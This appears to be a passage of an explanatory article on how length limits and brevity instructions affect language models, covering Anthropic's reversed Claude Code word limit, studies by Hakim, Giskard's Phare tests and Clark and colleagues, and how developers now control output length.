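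Several weeks of internal testing showed no decline, so Anthropic released the new prompt with Opus 4.7 on 16 April. While investigating users' complaints, it ran a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the prompt one at a time to see the effect of each (ablation). One evaluation showed a 3 per cent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic reversed the change on 20 April.

Anthropic found two other faults in the same investigation. It had lowered Claude Code's default amount of reasoning on 4 March and reversed the change on 7 April. On 26 March it had introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning from some sessions, and it fixed the bug on 10 April. Both faults had already been fixed when Anthropic introduced the word limit, although InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* calls the three changes overlapping. The limit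 can therefore explain only complaints from the last few days.

### How much a 3 per cent drop can show

A loss of this size is easy to miss. If a model completes 80 per cent of the 500 programming tasks in an evaluation, the difference between two separate runs has a standard error of √(2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or about 2.5 percentage points. A real loss of 3 points would therefore often look like chance. Comparing the two prompts task by task and repeating the runs both reduce the error.

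Anthropic doesn't report how many tasks or runs it used, or whether the 3 per cent drop is in percentage points. The more evaluations a company runs, the more likely at least one is to show a drop by chance. The same drop in two models makes chance a less likely explanation, but one evaluation is still weak evidence for the size of the effect.

The post also describes the cause in two ways, which can both be true. One passage attributes an "outsized effect" to this single addition, while the summary says it hurt coding quality "in combination with other prompt changes". Suppose a model completes 80 per cent of tasks with neither or only one of two new lines in its prompt, but 77 per cent with both. Removing either line from the full prompt recovers the 3 points, so an ablation would make each line look responsible for the whole loss, although neither does harm by itself.

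InfoQ mentions a Reddit user who reported that brevity instructions were still in the prompt after the reversal, and says the success of that user's workaround confirms Anthropic's diagnosis. But the workaround addressed five problems at once, including an instruction not to reread files, so its success can't show that brevity was to blame.

### When extra text does useful work

If a model has to answer immediately, the whole calculation must fit into one pass through its layers. If it writes intermediate steps first, later passes can use those steps as input. To multiply 17 by 24, a model can write 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, which leaves only an easy addition. In a model with 80 layers, an immediate answer allows a chain of 80 layer operations. Writing 20 tokens first extends the possible chain to 21 × 80, or 1,680.

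Other text contains no result that a later step could use. An opening such as "Great question, let me look into that for you" is the kind of padding that YapBench counts as excess. A word limit applies equally to padding and to text with results that a later step could use, so which gets cut depends on the model.

In Claude Code, the text between tool calls can also serve as notes for the model. If it writes that two other files depend on a setting, that sentence stays in the conversation and can prevent a mistake 20 steps later. Losing earlier text can make the model's work worse. When its earlier reasoning was deleted, Claude kept working but became forgetful and repetitive, and made odd tool choices.

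That bug removed the model's separate reasoning, whereas the word limit applied to the final response and the text between tool calls. The model could therefore still have worked things out in its reasoning, and Anthropic doesn't explain how the limit caused the loss. The 25-word limit on text between tool calls seems the more likely cause, because only final responses had an exception for tasks that need more detail.

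### A study in which brevity helped

Brevity had the opposite effect in Hakim's *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026). Hakim tested 31 models, with 0.5 to 405 billion parameters, on 1,485 problems from five established benchmarks. Small models did better than large ones on 115 of the problems, or 7.7 per cent. Hakim suspected that the large models were making errors because they wrote too much, and tested this by giving three small and four large models the 115 problems with three kinds of prompt.

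The ordinary prompt set no limit except on BoolQ, a collection of yes-or-no questions about short passages. The brief prompt asked for fewer than 50 words on mathematics problems, at most ten on BoolQ, and a letter with one sentence of explanation on multiple-choice questions. The third prompt asked for the answer alone.

| Prompt | Accuracy, large models | Accuracy, small models | Median length, large models |
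|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 84.4% | 197 tokens |
| Brief | 66.5% | 81.3% | 78 tokens |
| Answer only | 61.7% | 69.5% | 57 tokens |

The brief prompt raised the large models' accuracy by 26.3 points. But Hakim had chosen these problems because large models did badly on them with the ordinary prompt, then used that prompt as the baseline. The models always took the most probable token, so running the ordinary prompt again would reproduce nearly all the same failures.

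Suppose, as an extreme case, that a model gets 80 per cent of questions right under any wording, but each wording makes it fail on a different random fifth. Its accuracy on the questions it failed under one wording will be zero with that wording and about 80 per cent with any other, whether or not the other wording mentions brevity. The same effect should lower the scores of the small models, which had done unusually well on the selected problems, and their scores did fall.

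The real selection was less extreme, because it used averages over many models. Hakim acknowledges a further bias, that the gap between the four large models tested and the small ones was particularly wide, and therefore calls the reduction in the gap an upper bound. To separate the effect of brevity from that of selection, the study would need another new prompt without a length limit, or results for the other 1,370 problems. Even a true gain of 26.3 points on 7.7 per cent of the problems would add only 2 points to the overall score, and a loss of 2.2 points on the rest would cancel it.

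The brief prompt also asked for a letter, while the ordinary multiple-choice prompt contained only the question and the word "Answer:". The scoring program looked for a letter and marked a reply wrong if it found no clear choice. Some of the gain could therefore come from replies that were easier for the program to read. Hua's team found the same problem in older tests of prompt format.

Hakim's most striking claim is that brevity put the large models ahead on two benchmarks, one of school mathematics and one of scientific knowledge. These results come from only 13 mathematics problems and 11 science problems. The large models' 7.7-point lead in mathematics equals one problem.

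### The exception on BoolQ

BoolQ appears to show the opposite, since the large models' deficit grew from 23.5 to 24.3 points with the brief prompt. Hakim's explanation is that a model has to connect several sentences of the passage, so cutting its reasoning short causes errors.

The prompts don't support this explanation. The ordinary BoolQ prompt already told the model to answer with only "Yes" or "No", so the brief prompt, which asked for "Yes or No, and why" in at most ten words, allowed more text. The large models' accuracy also rose, by between 2 and 14 points according to the paper's confidence interval, so the gap can have widened only because the small models improved slightly more.

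Comparing the brief and answer-only prompts is a better test of whether written work helps, since Hakim used neither to select the problems. The large models scored 4.8 points higher with the brief prompt than with the answer-only prompt, and the small ones scored 11.8 points higher. Some explanation therefore seems to have helped, even on problems chosen to show the harm of long answers. The median of 57 tokens suggests that the large models often gave explanations even when told to give only the answer, so the benefit of written work could be larger than these differences.

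### Short answers to questions with a false premise

A short answer can also leave out a correction. For *Phare*, a set of safety tests from the company Giskard AI, Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025) turned material from satirical websites and ironic forum posts into serious-sounding questions in English, French and Spanish. One question is which country plans to send elite units to protect French institutions if a particular party wins the elections. In the paper's example of a bad answer, the model names Italy and invents a secret agreement between the two governments.

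The researchers used 876 prompts. The instructions in 446 of them asked for a short answer, for example "in a few words", and the rest did not mention length. Using several wordings of each kind made it less likely that one unusual phrase would determine the result. Three model judges decided by majority vote whether each answer presented the satire as fact.

Instructions to be brief made 11 of the 17 models, including GPT-4o and all three Claude models in the test, significantly worse at resisting the false claims, by up to 20 per cent. The other six, including GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, showed no significant effect, so brevity does not inevitably cause the loss. The judges would also have accepted a short answer such as "No such plan exists."

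Le Jeune and colleagues suggest that a demand for brevity leaves too little room to explain why a claim is false. The instruction may also hint that the user expects a name, and naming a country means accepting the premise of the question. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations. It also covers a narrow kind of question, and none of the models tested reasoned separately before answering. A newer model that does might detect the false premise before starting its short reply.

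Anthropic's 100-word limit left much more room for a correction than "a few words" would. But both are general instructions about length, so they apply to every request, including those where the extra sentence is the most important part of the answer.

### Shorter sentences that are harder to read

A model can also meet a length limit by packing the same content into fewer words. Clark, Martin and Mahowald argue in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026) that recent models have learned to write this way. They counted constructions that earlier psychology experiments had linked to slower or more difficult reading. The table gives examples from models' replies, each with a longer version.

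| Construction | Example from a model | Longer version |
|---|---|---|
| Relative clause without "that" | "the job you hate" | the job that you hate |
| Noun used as a verb | "calendar it" | put it in the calendar |
| Verb for living beings with a thing as its subject | "this asymmetry bites" | this asymmetry causes a problem |
| Stacked nouns | "horror movie soundtrack generator" | a program that generates soundtracks for horror movies |

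They also measured the distance between grammatically linked words and counted the word pairs that never occurred in a large reference collection. The nine main models were four Claude models, three versions of GPT-5.6, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5. Each model held ten conversations with a simulated user, looked for bugs in five software projects and wrote 70 essays.

All nine models used more unusual word pairs than people did, and more often gave things verbs that normally describe living beings. Both comparisons come from the essays, where the human texts were 2,934 well-graded ones by American school students. Experienced adult writers might also use rarer word combinations than these students.

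In conversation, most of the models also used longer grammatical connections, more stacked nouns and more relative clauses without "that" than the human texts, which were film and television subtitles. Scripted dialogue tends to have short, simple sentences, so almost any written advice about renting a flat or changing careers would look complicated next to it.

To compare texts with the same content, the researchers had a translation program turn each sentence into Japanese and back. Most of the difficult constructions became less common, which suggests that a plainer version was available. Translation programs tend to produce common wording, so they might simplify anyone's writing. But the translated text differed much less from the original for three smaller models (the two Llama models and the base version of Olmo, an open model), so translation alone can't account for the whole effect.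 The difference was larger for Olmo's chat model than for its base model, and larger still for its reasoning model.

### Training with a length penalty

Clark and colleagues think the cause is reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. A program rewards the right result whether or not a person could follow the text, and compact wording has an advantage because a model can process only a limited amount of text. They don't blame human feedback, which tends to reward longer answers.

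They tested part of this idea on a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. Its task was to turn a structured description of an event into one English sentence. Each event had two correct versions, most of which differed by one token, such as "the book the professor wrote" and "the book that the professor wrote". A program checked whether the sentence was correct and properly formatted, and the reward was

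reward = 1 if correct, otherwise 0, − λ × number of tokens

The penalty per token is λ, so two versions that differ by Δ tokens differ in reward by λΔ. Under a KL penalty, the ideal policy therefore multiplies the odds of the short version by exp(λΔ / β), just as a reward for length multiplies the odds of a longer answer. The runs with a KL penalty used a β of 0.04. If a model starts by choosing each version half the time, a λ of 0.01 should raise the short version's share to 56 per cent, a λ of 0.03 to 68 per cent and a λ of 0.1 to 92 per cent. In these runs, the share did rise gradually with λ. Without the KL penalty, every length penalty made the model leave out "that" more than 98 per cent of the time in the constructions it was trained on. People use both versions, depending on context. For example, they include "that" more often when the next words are hard to predict.

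With neither penalty, some training runs ended with the short version 0 per cent of the time and others with 100 per cent. Training could therefore produce an extreme preference even without a reward for brevity, so the length penalty explains only which version won.

The habit spread to other phrases with an optional "that", such as "sure (that)", which had not appeared in training. It spread much less to unrelated constructions. The researchers tested four, and only one shifted towards the shorter form ("the old house's roof" instead of "the roof of the old house"), and only without the KL penalty. One of the other three had little room to change because the model already used the shorter form nearly all the time.

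The experiment shows that a length penalty can change a model's grammar without any instruction to write densely. It doesn't show that this happened to the commercial models, whose training methods are largely secret. Clark and colleagues did not test whether the penalty also produces stacked nouns or nouns used as verbs. No people read the texts, so the researchers inferred reading difficulty from earlier research on similar constructions. They call the training experiment a proof of concept.

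Their explanation is compatible with the evidence that chatbots write too much, because an answer can be made of dense sentences and still contain five unnecessary paragraphs. Human raters may encourage the extra paragraphs, and training on checkable tasks may encourage the density, but no experiment has yet combined the two.

Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than Opus 5 in 19 of 21 comparisons of difficult constructions, and the difference was clear in eight. The Physics arXiv Blog (2026), in *AI writing has become harder to read. This is why*, cites this as evidence that developers can train models to be readable. The improvement shows that newer models need not be harder to read, but Anthropic could have achieved it in several ways and may not have intended it.

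### How developers control length now

Besides training and prompts, developers can limit how much a model reasons before and between its visible answers. Claude Code has an effort setting for this. More effort usually gives better results but takes longer and uses more of a subscriber's allowance. Anthropic lowered the default from high to medium in March 2026, after finding in its own tests that medium effort gave slightly worse results with much shorter waits. Users complained that the tool seemed less intelligent, but most left the setting at medium even after Anthropic made it more visible. The company therefore restored high effort as the default in April and set an even higher default for Opus 4.7.

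Effort is separate from the length of the final answer. A model can reason for several minutes and then reply in one sentence, whereas a strict limit on all text would force a choice between reasoning and brevity. Reducing effort to shorten the reply may remove the useful work and leave the padding.

In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026), an interview published in July 2026, Cat Wu and Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic said that the team had cut Claude Code's system prompt by 80 per cent for its newest models, including Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. They said the team had removed many examples because the models' own ideas were more creative, and many prohibitions because these could conflict with what a user asked for later.

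Wu described instructions that were wrong in 10 per cent of cases. For example, the old prompt told Claude always to verify changes to a user interface, even if the user only wanted a quick text correction. A 25-word limit has the same weakness. It may suit most notes between tool calls, but some findings need more words.

Older models still receive the full prompt. After the April incident, Anthropic promised to restrict changes meant for one model to that model. The word limit was a response to the wordiness of Opus 4.7, but it also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic also said it would run a broad set of evaluations for every change to the system prompt, continue to test lines separately and introduce risky changes gradually. In July, Willison asked whether the team could be sure that a change to the prompt improved the results, and Wu replied that the team did not have "complete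 confidence".

OpenAI has also reduced its written rules about style. Its Model Spec publicly describes how its models should behave, and OpenAI's *sharing the latest model spec* describes an earlier version with a section of default guidance on formatting and delivery, including bullet points and code. On 29 October 2026 the company reorganised the document around five values and retired much of the detailed style guidance, as Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the broader aim is for models to use good judgement in situations that their instructions don't address.

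Removing a rule from the Model Spec doesn't change a model that OpenAI has already trained. The company can also adjust style by updating a model. In February 2026, it announced a version of GPT-5.2 Instant with a more measured tone, meant to suit each conversation better.
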